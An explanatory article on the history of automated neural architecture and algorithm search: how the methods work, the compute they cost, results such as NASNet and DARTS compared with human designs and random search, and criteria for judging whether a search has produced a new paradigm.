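# The track record of automated neural architecture and algorithm search

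## How automated search works, and the question put to it

Automated neural architecture and algorithm search uses computers to design parts of a machine-learning system that researchers would otherwise design by hand: the layout of a neural network, the small formulas inside it, or the procedure that trains it. A program proposes a design, tests it, records a score and uses the scores so far to pick the next design. The idea is decades old, but it became a busy field only after 2016. Since 2023, large language models have proposed a growing share of the designs.

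### What there is to design

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. One common curve, ReLU, turns every negative sum into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Without a bend in the curve, the units would only multiply and add, and a single layer could compute anything a hundred layers could.

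A network's architecture is the number, type and width of its layers and how they connect, which a designer chooses before training starts. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights (filters) across a picture and so respond to the same pattern wherever it appears. Today's language models mostly use the Transformer, an architecture that processes each word using the words around it.

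Training sets the weights. It needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and it needs a way to bring that number down. In gradient descent, the computer works out for each weight w how the loss L would change if w rose slightly, and then moves w a little in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η · (∂L/∂w)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. With a weight of 2.0, a slope of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1.7. The computer repeats this for each batch of examples, and one full pass through the training data is called an epoch.

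The optimizer is the rule for turning slopes into steps. The line above is the simplest optimizer. Momentum adds a running average of past slopes, so that steps in a consistent direction build up. Adam, for years the usual choice, also divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent slopes. People invented all of these, and other rules could replace them. An optimizer is one kind of update rule, which is any procedure that changes a model's parameters after each batch of data or experience.

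A network can memorise its training examples, so researchers hold some data back. They fit the weights on a training set, compare designs on a validation set, and use a test set only at the end. Much of the early work used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes.

### Three parts and two loops

The search for architectures is called neural architecture search (NAS). *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides it into three parts, which also apply to searches for formulas and whole algorithms.

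The search space is the set of all candidates the search can propose. Common spaces for architectures contain from a few thousand to more than 10^20 candidates, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023). People decide what a space includes. For one well-known space, described in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues listed 13 operations that were already common in hand-designed image networks and fixed the network's overall structure themselves. A large space built from primitive parts is more likely to contain a surprising design than a small one full of good human decisions, but it takes far longer to search.

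The search strategy is the method for choosing which candidate to try next. Random search draws candidates without using earlier scores. An evolutionary search keeps a population of scored candidates, copies a good one with a small change, scores the copy and adds it to the population. Reinforcement learning uses a second network, the controller, to generate designs, and adjusts its weights after each round to make high-scoring designs more likely. Gradient-based methods replace the choice between, say, three operations with a weighted blend of all three, then adjust the proportions by gradient descent.

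The evaluator is the automatic procedure that scores each candidate, usually by training a model with it and measuring the model's performance on the validation set.

Put together, the three parts form two nested loops. White and colleagues write the whole problem in one line:

minimise over a in A: L_val(w\*(a), a), where w\*(a) = the w that minimises L_train(w, a)

The right-hand side is the inner loop, which trains the weights w of one architecture a to minimize the loss on the training set. The left-hand side is the outer loop, which searches the space A for the architecture whose trained weights give the lowest loss on the validation set. The same structure applies to a search for an optimizer, except that a stands for the update rule and the inner loop uses it to train a network.

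The inner loop has much more information to work with than the outer loop. Each inner step calculates a slope for every weight, which gives the direction in which to adjust millions of weights at once. The outer loop typically gets one number for each complete training run, which doesn't show which part of the design was responsible for the result.

### A search with 64 candidates

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), a Google Brain paper, made the field popular. For each convolutional layer, its controller chose a filter height (1, 3, 5 or 7), a filter width (1, 3, 5 or 7) and a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). As a simplified example, suppose that every layer of a small network shares the same three settings. There are then 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidates.

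Suppose too that training one candidate in full takes ten hours on one graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of this work. Scoring all 64 would take 640 hours, or nearly 27 days. So the researcher uses a proxy task, a smaller and faster test in place of full training. Each candidate trains for a few epochs on a fraction of the images, which takes six minutes. Scoring all 64 now takes 6.4 hours. Training the best three in full adds 30 hours, for a total of about a day and a half.

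With a budget of only 16 proxy scores, the search strategy starts to matter. Sixteen random draws have a one-in-four chance of including the single best candidate, and about a 69% chance of including at least one of the best four. An evolutionary search might instead score seven candidates at random, take the winner, and use the other nine scores on its neighbours, the designs that differ from it in exactly one choice. This improves on random sampling if good designs tend to be neighbours of better ones, but otherwise does no better.

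The proxy can also mislead. For example, a design with small filters might reach 72% accuracy in six minutes while a design with large filters reaches 70%, because the bigger network learns more slowly. After ten hours, the figures might be 91% and 93%. If the search fully trains only the proxy's winner, it discards the better design and the mistake goes undetected.

Real search spaces grow quickly as layers are added. If each layer has its own settings, two layers give 4,096 candidates and fifteen give about 10^27. Zoph and Le's image search trained 12,800 networks. In a second search, for the repeating unit of a network that processes text one word at a time, they allowed 15,000 attempts in a space of roughly 6 × 10^16 candidates, or about one attempt for every four trillion candidates.

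### The cost of a score

Each step of the outer loop requires a complete run of the inner loop, so the compute needed to score one candidate limits how many candidates a search can try and how large and realistic each trial can be. Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs, each for 50 epochs on thumbnail-sized photographs. Zoph and Vasudevan's team reported that the search took 28 days, which works out to 22,400 GPU-days. Elsken and colleagues reported three to four weeks.

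The 2017 search by Zoph and colleagues used 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. After allowing for newer chips, they estimated that it was about seven times faster than the earlier search. The speed-up came from searching only for a building block, or cell, using CIFAR-10 as a proxy for ImageNet, a much bigger collection of full-sized photographs. The team then stacked copies of the winning cell into a larger network for ImageNet.

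Searching directly on the larger data would have taken far longer. A method called NSGANet needed 96 hours on one GPU for the small CIFAR datasets. *NASTransfer* (2020) estimated that the same search would take more than a year and a half on the standard ImageNet collection, and about 19 years on the full version with some 22,000 classes.

Researchers have therefore put much effort into evaluating candidates with less compute. They train for fewer epochs, on less data, on smaller images or with thinner networks. They also extrapolate from the first part of a training run. With weight sharing, they train one large network that contains every candidate as a sub-network, then score each candidate using the weights it inherits. According to Elsken and colleagues, weight sharing cut the compute needed for a search from thousands of GPU-days to a few. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search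 and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, note that the savings come with a noisier or less faithful estimate of how good each candidate is.

*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) measured how faithfully short training predicts the results of full training. It defined a space of 15,625 cells (six connections, five options for each) and trained every one. Scores from a 12-epoch run were a good proxy for scores from the full 200 epochs, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Scores read at epoch 12 of a 200-epoch run had a correlation of only 0.75, despite taking the same amount of training. They were less reliable because the learning rate shrinks towards zero over a planned run, and the 12-epoch run had completed that schedule while the 200-epoch run had barely begun it.

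Shared weights did worse in some cases. The correlation between shared-weight scores and true accuracy ranged from about zero to 0.90, depending on the method and on how the network normalises its signals. Dong and Yang also compared accuracies across validation and test sets and across image collections, and found that the correlations dropped sharply among the top performers, which is a problem because a search has to choose among them.

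### From 2016 to 2026

White and colleagues trace architecture search back to at least the late 1980s, when researchers used evolutionary methods to propose tiny networks and gradient descent to train them, but the modern record starts with Zoph and Le.

| From | Kind of search | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NAS with reinforcement learning | Layers and connections |
| 2017 | Searched formulas | Activation functions, optimizers |
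| 2020 | AutoML-Zero | The whole learning algorithm, built from basic mathematical operations |
| 2023 | LLM-guided evolution | Program code, with a language model writing the changes |
| 2024 | Research agents | Experiments that a language model proposes, runs and interprets |

These approaches overlap, and researchers kept using the older ones after newer ones arrived. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are the best-known LLM-guided systems, and the AI Scientist (2024) is an early research agent.

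The newest systems relax some of the old constraints more than others. In *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), Yu, Jiu and colleagues have one language-model agent suggest a design and a second write it as code, with no starting network and no hand-specified search space. The system still evaluates each candidate with a short training run on a fixed task and fixed data, and only three finalists are fully trained. In *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), from the AI company doubleAI, an agent inspects a network's internal state in the middle of training and changes its data, objective, update rule or architecture, so the loop that trains a candidate is no longer cleanly separate from the loop that chooses the next one.

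### Improvement or new paradigm?

AI companies are now trying to automate AI research as a whole. Without that, architecture search might have stayed a specialist subject. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Forecasters care because this could lead to takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, since replaced by the same team's newer model, had a median of about one year between an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and superintelligence. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, records disagreement among experts about how likely a dramatic acceleration is, but treats it as a possible source of major strategic surprise.

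How abruptly AI advances depends partly on what kind of discovery automated research can make. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in an AI policy newsletter, distinguishes faster progress within the familiar kind of AI from a change in the nature of AI itself. The second would be more abrupt. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a sudden, localised takeoff from a simple core of intelligence that nobody has yet discovered. He takes the human brain as proof that such a core can exist. If automated search can find something like this, the takeoff could happen without a human having the idea first.

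Sakana AI, a Japanese company whose technology chief co-invented the Transformer, builds these systems. It observes that today's standard components work so well that researchers can keep making progress by tweaking them (Sakana AI, 2026). The company suspects that major breakthroughs remain and regards self-improving AI as one natural way to look for them, though perhaps not the one that will succeed.

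The searches since 2016 offer some direct evidence, because each used a computer to look for a better way to build or train a learning system. Did any of them produce a new paradigm, or did they only improve the one they started from?

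## What would count as a new paradigm

Whether a search found a new paradigm depends on how new the parts of its design are and how far the consequences reach. These are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. For example, a strange activation function that nobody uses is new but has no consequences, while a better ratio of training data to model size contains no new part but can still save a laboratory most of its computing budget.

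### Four grades of novelty

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems design machine-learning experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted the submissions into four grades, and none of the 540 AI submissions they labelled reached the highest. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, uses a different scale, and the last column of the table gives its nearest label for each grade.

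| Grade | Definition | Example, starting from Adam | Nearest METR labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows a recipe from a paper, a software library or standard practice | Adam with a better learning rate | Imported; shallow |
| Composed | Combines known parts in a new way, each essentially as published | Adam with two published add-ons that nobody had used together | Imported or adapted; shallow to moderate, occasionally deep |
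| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one known part | Adam with one running average per layer in place of one per weight | Adapted; moderate or deep |
| Invented | Has at least one structural part that does not exist in the literature | An optimizer built on a quantity that no earlier optimizer calculated | Invented; deep or breakthrough |

METR gave two labels to each record in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The first describes whether the idea was imported directly from a paper or library, adapted with significant changes, or invented in the contest. The second describes how deep the change was. Adjusting a setting is shallow, and an adaptation that takes expertise is moderate. A deep change is a novel idea or a non-obvious borrowing from another field. A breakthrough is a new research contribution that others adopt widely, such as Muon,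 an optimizer from the contest that was later used to train much larger models.

The two scales match only loosely. An idea can be borrowed from a distant field with every part left as published, and it then counts as deep on METR's scale but only as composed on Jaffe and Sherburn's. METR's top label depends on a discovery's consequences as well as its newness, so nobody can assign it on the day of the discovery.

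Judgments of novelty also depend on whether one assesses a whole work or each claim in it. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues for judging one claim at a time, because most papers, even highly novel ones, are not new in every contribution, and experts often disagree about whole proposals. The paper audited seven automatic novelty checks and found that those that rejected the most unoriginal work also rejected the most ideas that human researchers later published. A strict checker's verdict of "nothing new" is therefore weak evidence unless one also knows how often it wrongly rejects new ideas.

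### Paradigms and the rules of a space

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave "paradigm" its current meaning in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He applied the word to achievements that are unprecedented enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* played this role in the eighteenth century, when physicists took light to be particles. The wave theory of Young and Fresnel replaced it in the nineteenth. Between such changes, researchers do normal science, which means they take the paradigm for granted and solve puzzles inside it. Kuhn compares them to a chess player who tries out moves but never tests the rules.

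Neither property requires new parts. Kuhn observes that new paradigms usually keep much of the old vocabulary and apparatus but relate them in new ways. Robert Boyle's definition of a chemical element paraphrased a traditional one, and he offered it only to argue that no such thing exists. But he helped change how the notion of an element related to laboratory work and to chemical theory.

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within a "conceptual space", an accepted style of thinking whose rules are mostly unstated. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of those rules, so that ideas become possible that could not have arisen before. For example,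 Kekulé dropped the assumption that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms when he proposed that benzene is a ring, and this opened up aromatic chemistry.

The fact that a program searches a fixed set of candidates does not prove that it can never produce a new paradigm. A conceptual space is very like a search space, so such a program explores by definition, but Boden concedes that exploration and transformation have no sharp boundary. Any change of rule, however trivial, allows structures that the old rules did not, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) adds that one can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration only by fixing a starting point.

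The result of an automated search can be compared with at least two starting points, the space its programmers defined and the field's current assumptions. If the programmers supply only elementary arithmetic and the program arrives at a learning rule that breaks with all current practice, the result is exploration relative to the program's space and transformation relative to the field's assumptions. If they supply 13 standard operations and a fixed outline, as Zoph and colleagues did in 2017, very little in the space could transform anything.

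*Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) combines Boden's account with Kuhn's in a mathematical model that represents ideas as a graph. It proves that changes to the graph's axioms have the most potential to transform the rest. On this view, a paradigm change is a change in the assumptions that other ideas rest on, and the novelty of individual parts matters much less.

### Where the Transformer came from

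*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. The architecture clearly redirected the field, so any sensible definition of a new paradigm must include it.

At its core is attention, which lets a network draw on relevant information from anywhere in a text. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with every word's key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

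Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all the words, d is the length of each key, and the softmax function produces the weights.

Attention predated the transformer, but earlier systems mostly attached it to a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, describes the studies between 2015 and 2017 as mostly modifying attention or applying it to different tasks. Self-attention, in which the words of one text attend to one another, had already worked for reading comprehension and summarisation. The transformer also reused the encoder-decoder layout, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), layer normalization (which rescales the numbers passing between layers) and the Adam optimizer.

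The changes in "Attention Is All You Need" look modest. One was to divide the dot product of each query and key by √d, where d is their dimension. If the entries of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so with d = 64 its typical size is around 8. The team suspected that such large values leave the softmax with almost no slope to learn from, and dividing by 8 brings them back to around 1. The team also ran eight small attention operations in parallel instead of one large one, with a similar amount of total computation, and marked each word's position with sine and cosine waves.

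A strict grader could call the Transformer "composed", since nearly every part came from elsewhere. "Modified" is easier to defend, given its changes to attention, and a generous grader might count the eight parallel attention operations as an invention. Experts disagreed at the time. In the published NIPS reviews of *Attention is All you Need* (2017), one reviewer found none of the underlying techniques "strikingly novel" but called the combination a major achievement. Another called the architecture "entirely novel".

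Boden's scheme fits the Transformer better than the four grades do. The grades mostly measure what a designer adds, but the decisive step here was dropping the rule that a network for sequences needs recurrence or convolution. A few earlier models had used attention without a recurrent network, but Vaswani and colleagues knew of none that turned one sequence into another using self-attention alone. A recurrent layer needs n successive steps to process n words, while an attention layer processes them all at once and connects any two directly, so researchers could train on far more text in the same time.

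### Three more human discoveries

Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates all the slopes for gradient descent in one backward pass through a network, is an application of the chain rule of calculus. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general algorithm in 1970, sixteen years before Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed how much neural networks could learn with it. As a contribution to neural networks in 1986, it was at most composed, yet nearly all of deep learning uses it.

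Residual networks (2015) use a shortcut to carry each layer's input past the layer. Highway networks had used similar shortcuts a few months earlier, with a learned gate on each, and residual networks removed the gates. This small change made networks of more than a hundred layers practical, and the Transformer has such a shortcut around every sub-layer.

Adam (2014) combined two existing methods and added a correction for the start of training. It also became a default almost everywhere, but it only made existing networks more convenient to train and didn't give researchers a new kind of system to study. Wide adoption alone therefore doesn't seem enough to make a method a new paradigm.

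### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used compute multipliers to find a measurable difference between the Transformer and Adam. If an old method needs ten times as much computation as a new one to reach the same loss, the new method has a multiplier of 10. Researchers usually treat this number as fixed when they estimate progress, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with the amount of compute.

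In one study, researchers trained language models with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and swapped out one component at a time. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared a modern Transformer with the LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

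The gap widens because the two architectures improve at different rates. The reducible part of the loss fell roughly as a power of compute, C^(−α) for the old architecture and C^(−β) for the new one. The multiplier is constant if α and β are equal, and grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/β) if β is larger. For example, with α = 0.08 and β = 0.10 it grows as C^0.2, so a million times more compute makes it about 16 times larger.

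Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, the team estimated a total multiplier of about 3,360 over the LSTM. Switching to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, the 2022 "Chinchilla" finding that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion contributed 3.7, and all other changes contributed 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms, and the first two account for 88% of the total. The Chinchilla result is a tuned recipe under the four grades, and its value still grows at large scale.

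Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent was less than twofold and seemed to be the same at every size. But Adam may matter more than that figure suggests, because without it or a similar optimizer, the Transformer might have looked like a bad idea. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with plain gradient descent and large batches, and a NIPS reviewer who reimplemented the Transformer reported that simple gradient descent seemed to fail.

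The large figures depend on a long extrapolation. The fitted curves start at 10^16 operations, and the 2023 estimate is for 1.3 × 10^22. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, but better settings for the LSTM could shrink that gap. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted statistical models to historical data and found that changes in the exponents had contributed almost nothing. The later experiments test this more directly by comparing architectures under controlled conditions, but at a very small scale.

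*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another explanation, that researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up compute. If so, a gain that grows with compute is typical of the past decade's paradigm changes, and a field with a fixed compute budget might have found a different kind.

Automated search can undervalue ideas whose benefit grows with scale, because it scores candidates on small proxy tasks, where those ideas look least impressive. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. The Transformer was a milder case, since it beat the LSTM in the small runs as well.

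The choice of baseline can also create the appearance of progress. A mixture-of-experts Transformer, which activates only part of the network for each word, has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer. Its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as training budgets rise, even though the design does not improve.

### Late recognition and hindsight

Adoption is a slow sign of a new paradigm. Copernicus made few converts for almost a century, and Newton's work took more than half a century to win general acceptance, particularly on the Continent. The early evidence was often thin. According to Kuhn, Copernican astronomy hardly predicted the positions of the planets better than Ptolemy's until Kepler. Kuhn concludes that the sciences would have very few revolutions if hard-headed people judged each new candidate from the start by its relative ability to solve problems.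 An evaluator in an automated search scores candidates this way.

Machine learning probably changes faster than the fields in Kuhn's examples did. His rival camps disagreed about which problems mattered, whereas machine learning researchers share many tests, and Kuhn says that strikingly better numerical results win converts. The Transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than two points on BLEU, a standard translation score. Before the conference took place, one reviewer called it "the talk of the community" and said that many people were trying to replicate it. Backpropagation took much longer to catch on. A lack of adoption therefore counts heavily against a design from 2017 but only lightly against one from 2026.

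The opposite problem is that almost any idea looks like a recombination once one knows its ingredients. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, reports an analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions that found every one to be a combination. On this account, even special relativity is a combination of ideas. Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, studied United States patents from 1790 to 2010 using the codes that examiners assign to the technologies behind each invention's novelty. About 77% of the patents had at least two codes. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, but new combinations kept appearing at a steady rate of roughly six per ten patents.

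If most human invention is composed, a search that produces only composed designs has not shown itself to be worse than people. The comparison has to use the same grader on both. It also has to ignore what everyone learned afterwards, and Simonton offers a definition of creativity that helps with this:

c = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v)

Here p is how likely the idea was to come up at the outset, u is how useful it proved, and v is how much the scientist already knew about its usefulness. All three run from 0 to 1. Simonton applies the formula to one person's thinking, but the same principle applies to a field. Only u depends on how the idea performs when tested, while p and v describe the situation beforehand, so a fair grader has to compare an idea with the literature that existed when it was proposed.

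### The tests for automated search

Four questions apply to each design that automated search has produced:

1. How new was each part when the search found it, by a standard that graders also apply to human work?
2. Did the design change a rule that the field took for granted? If so, did the search make the change, or had people already written it into the search space?
3. Does the design beat a well-tuned version of the best method of its time, and does its advantage hold or grow with more compute?
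4. Have other researchers adopted it widely and built a new line of work on it, given the time they have had?

A design counts as a new paradigm only if the answer to the fourth question is yes, and such a design usually also shows a growing advantage under the third. If a design is too recent to have spread, the judgment has to rest mostly on the second and third questions. The first question cannot settle the matter, because whether a design was composed or invented does not determine whether it redirects a field.

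## Neural architecture search and the random-search test

Between 2016 and 2018, automated searches produced image networks that matched or beat the best human designs on standard tests. In 2019, three groups compared popular search methods with random choice from the same search spaces and found only a small gap. Much of the networks' performance came from how people had built the search spaces and tuned the training.

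### A controller that learns from rewards

Zoph and Le's controller is a small recurrent network that generates a design one choice at a time, layer by layer. For each choice, it scores every option, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program samples one option from these probabilities and feeds it back into the network, so later choices can depend on earlier ones.

The program then trains the finished design and calculates a reward R, the cube of the design's best validation accuracy in the last five epochs. Cubing increases the differences in reward between good networks, so going from 90% to 91% accuracy raises the reward by about 0.025 instead of 0.01.

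The controller can't use ordinary gradient descent on this reward, because a filter height is either 3 or 5 and the reward has no slope between them. Zoph and Le used a policy gradient, a method that adjusts the probabilities of the choices made:

θ ← θ + η · (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | earlier choices; θ)

Here θ stands for the controller's weights, η is the step size, aₜ is the t-th choice, and b is a running average of earlier networks' results. In practice the program averages this update over a batch of networks.

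Suppose the four filter heights each have a probability of 0.25, the controller picks 5, and the network reaches 90% accuracy. R is then 0.729, and if b is 0.70, R − b is 0.029. The log-probability has a slope of 0.75 with respect to the score of the chosen height and −0.25 with respect to each of the others, so height 5 becomes slightly more likely. At 88% accuracy, R would be 0.681 and height 5 would become less likely. The probability of every other choice in the design moves in the same direction as that of height 5, whether or not the choice helped, so the useful choices stand out only after many networks.

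The best of the 12,800 image networks had an error of 4.47% on CIFAR-10. DenseNet, a human design in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier ones, had reached 3.74%, and a later version reached 3.46%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered their network's error to 3.65%. Their claim to have beaten a comparable human design by 0.09 percentage points depends on this manual step.

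The text search did better. Zoph and Le tested it on Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The best cell the search found had a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. When they replaced the LSTM in Google's translation system with this cell, the system gained 0.5 BLEU points.

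### Searching for a cell

Zoph and colleagues made the problem smaller in 2017 by searching for two small cells, one that keeps the size of the image and one that halves it. Each cell has five blocks, and the controller makes five choices for each block: two inputs from earlier in the network, an operation to apply to each, and whether to add or concatenate the results. The controller therefore makes 50 choices in total, however deep the final network is.

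People made the remaining decisions. They set the order of the cells and the number of copies and filters, and they doubled the number of filters whenever the image shrank. They also devised a training method that randomly drops paths through the cell, with a probability that rises as training proceeds, and found that it improved the final networks significantly.

The result, NASNet, reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, 1.2 points above the best published human design. SENet, a then-unpublished human design, had the same accuracy but needed 42.3 billion multiply-add operations per image, compared with NASNet's 23.8 billion. NASNet's accuracy advantage was larger among networks small enough for a phone, where it scored 74.0% and the best human design, ShuffleNet, scored 70.9%.

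### Evolution with a fixed lifespan

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, explored nearly the same space with a much simpler method:

1. Train 100 random designs. These are the population.
2. Draw 25 of them at random and take the most accurate as the parent.
3. Copy the parent with one random change, either a different operation or a different input for one part of a cell.
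4. Train the copy for 25 epochs and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest design, however good it is, and return to step 2.

The last step is unusual because standard versions remove poor designs and keep good ones indefinitely. Training is noisy, so a mediocre design that once got a lucky score could keep producing offspring for the whole search. With a fixed lifespan, a design survives only if its descendants inherit it and score well again when retrained. Real and colleagues tested this explanation in an artificial search space where noise was the only difficulty, and the fixed lifespan helped there.

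The search trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days. Its best design, AmoebaNet-A, matched NASNet at the same size. An enlarged version with 469 million parameters set an ImageNet accuracy record of 83.9%.

In five runs of each method, evolution and reinforcement learning reached similar final accuracies, and both beat random search. Evolution improved faster early on and found networks that needed less computation. Real and colleagues also looked for design principles in the results and found that the successful cells sent unusually many branches directly to the output. Further tests confirmed that this raised accuracy, but the human designers of an earlier network, ResNeXt, had already found the same pattern.

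### Sharing the weights

Both methods train thousands of networks and then discard their weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which keeps the weights and shares them among candidates, each of which is a path through one large network.

The program alternates between two phases. First it holds the controller fixed and trains the shared weights on one pass through the data, using designs that the controller samples. Then it holds the weights fixed and trains the controller, typically for 2,000 steps, with accuracy on small batches of validation images as the reward. At the end it samples several designs, picks the one with the best score and retrains it from scratch.

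*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameters Sharing* describes a search that took less than 16 hours on one GPU and found an image network with a 2.89% error. Its text result is less certain. The preprint reported a perplexity of 55.8 on Penn Treebank, and the conference version reported 56.3, which Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce with the code they had.

Sharing weights saves computation, but *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that it also prevents any single architecture from reaching its best performance during the search. If the best design needs particular weights, training the other designs will keep moving the shared weights away from them.

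### Turning choices into proportions

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller. Their method applies every candidate operation to each connection in the cell and blends the results:

output = Σₒ pₒ · o(x), with pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(α)

Each operation o has an adjustable score α, and the softmax turns the scores into proportions. If convolution, pooling and the identity (which leaves the signal unchanged) have scores of 1, 0 and 0, their proportions are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. A small change in a score makes a small change in the output, so the computer can calculate a slope for every score and improve them all together.

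The scores α belong to the outer loop of the search, which uses the validation set, and the weights w to the inner loop, which uses the training set. Training the weights fully after each change in the scores would take far too long, so DARTS looks ahead by one training step of size ξ and uses the slope

∇_α L_val(w − ξ · ∇_w L_train(w, α), α)

It moves the scores down this slope, takes one ordinary training step for the weights, and repeats. Setting ξ to zero skips the look-ahead and saves time, but gives worse networks. Keeping the two data sets separate matters more. When Liu and colleagues fitted scores and weights alternately on the combined data, the resulting network's error was 4.16%, worse than their random baseline of 3.29%.

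At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the strongest operations and deletes the rest. In the example above, it would keep the convolution and remove 42% of the blend. During the search, it runs every operation at once, which takes so much memory that it uses an eight-cell network, while the final network has 20 cells. The search therefore never evaluates the winning design in the form people would use.

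### Searched networks and their human rivals

These are the main results on CIFAR-10. All but the first two rows used cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image.

| Design | Search cost (GPU-days) | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-BC (human) | – | 25.6 million | 3.46% |
| Zoph and Le, widened by hand | 22,400 | 37.4 million | 3.65% |
| Shake-Shake (human) | – | 26.2 million | 2.56% |
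| NASNet-A, large | 2,000 | 27.6 million | 2.40% |
| AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | 2.8 million | 2.55% |
| ENAS | 0.5 | 4.6 million | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 4 | 3.3 million | 2.76% |

In two years, the compute needed for a search fell by a factor of several thousand, while the error hardly changed. NASNet-A's lead over the human-designed Shake-Shake also depended on cutout, a training trick that people had invented. NASNet-A's error was 0.16 points lower with cutout, but without it Shake-Shake was ahead, at 2.86% against 2.97%. Cutout lowered the error of the small version of NASNet-A by 0.76 points, so it made more difference than the choice between a searched network and a human-designed one.

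The text cells did not transfer well. The DARTS cell reached a perplexity of 55.7 on Penn Treebank, slightly better than the 56.0 that Liu and colleagues listed for the best human-designed model. On WikiText-2, a larger dataset, the same cell scored 69.6, worse than both a carefully tuned ordinary LSTM (66.0) and the best human-designed model (63.3).

### Comparing search with chance

Random search draws many designs from the search space and keeps the best, whereas random sampling draws only one, which shows how good an average design in the space is. The 2019 critics used both comparisons. A search method has to beat random search to justify its added complexity.

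Li and Talwalkar noted that earlier papers had tried few random designs. Pham and colleagues had tried one, and Liu and colleagues had tried 24 on CIFAR-10. For a harder comparison, Li and Talwalkar used random search with early stopping, which trains every candidate for one epoch, then repeatedly keeps the best quarter and trains them four times as long. With 256 candidates, five rounds take at most 1,280 epochs in total, while training all of them for 256 epochs would take 65,536.

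Li and Talwalkar's random search tried more than 700 designs from the DARTS space in nine GPU-days. The best had an average error of 3.03%, compared with 2.78% in their own run of DARTS, which took a similar time. They also combined random search with weight sharing. For each batch of data, they trained a random path through the shared network, then used the shared weights to score thousands of random designs. The error with this version was 2.85% in the first run and averaged 2.92% over six runs. On Penn Treebank, it beat DARTS in one run (a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.9) and lost in another (56.5).

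On images, DARTS finished only 0.07 points ahead of random search with shared weights, a difference of seven images in a test set of 10,000. Random search needed tuning to get this close. It averaged 3.45% error in preliminary trials with the settings that Liu and colleagues had used for DARTS, and Li and Talwalkar reduced this to 3.03% by trying further settings.

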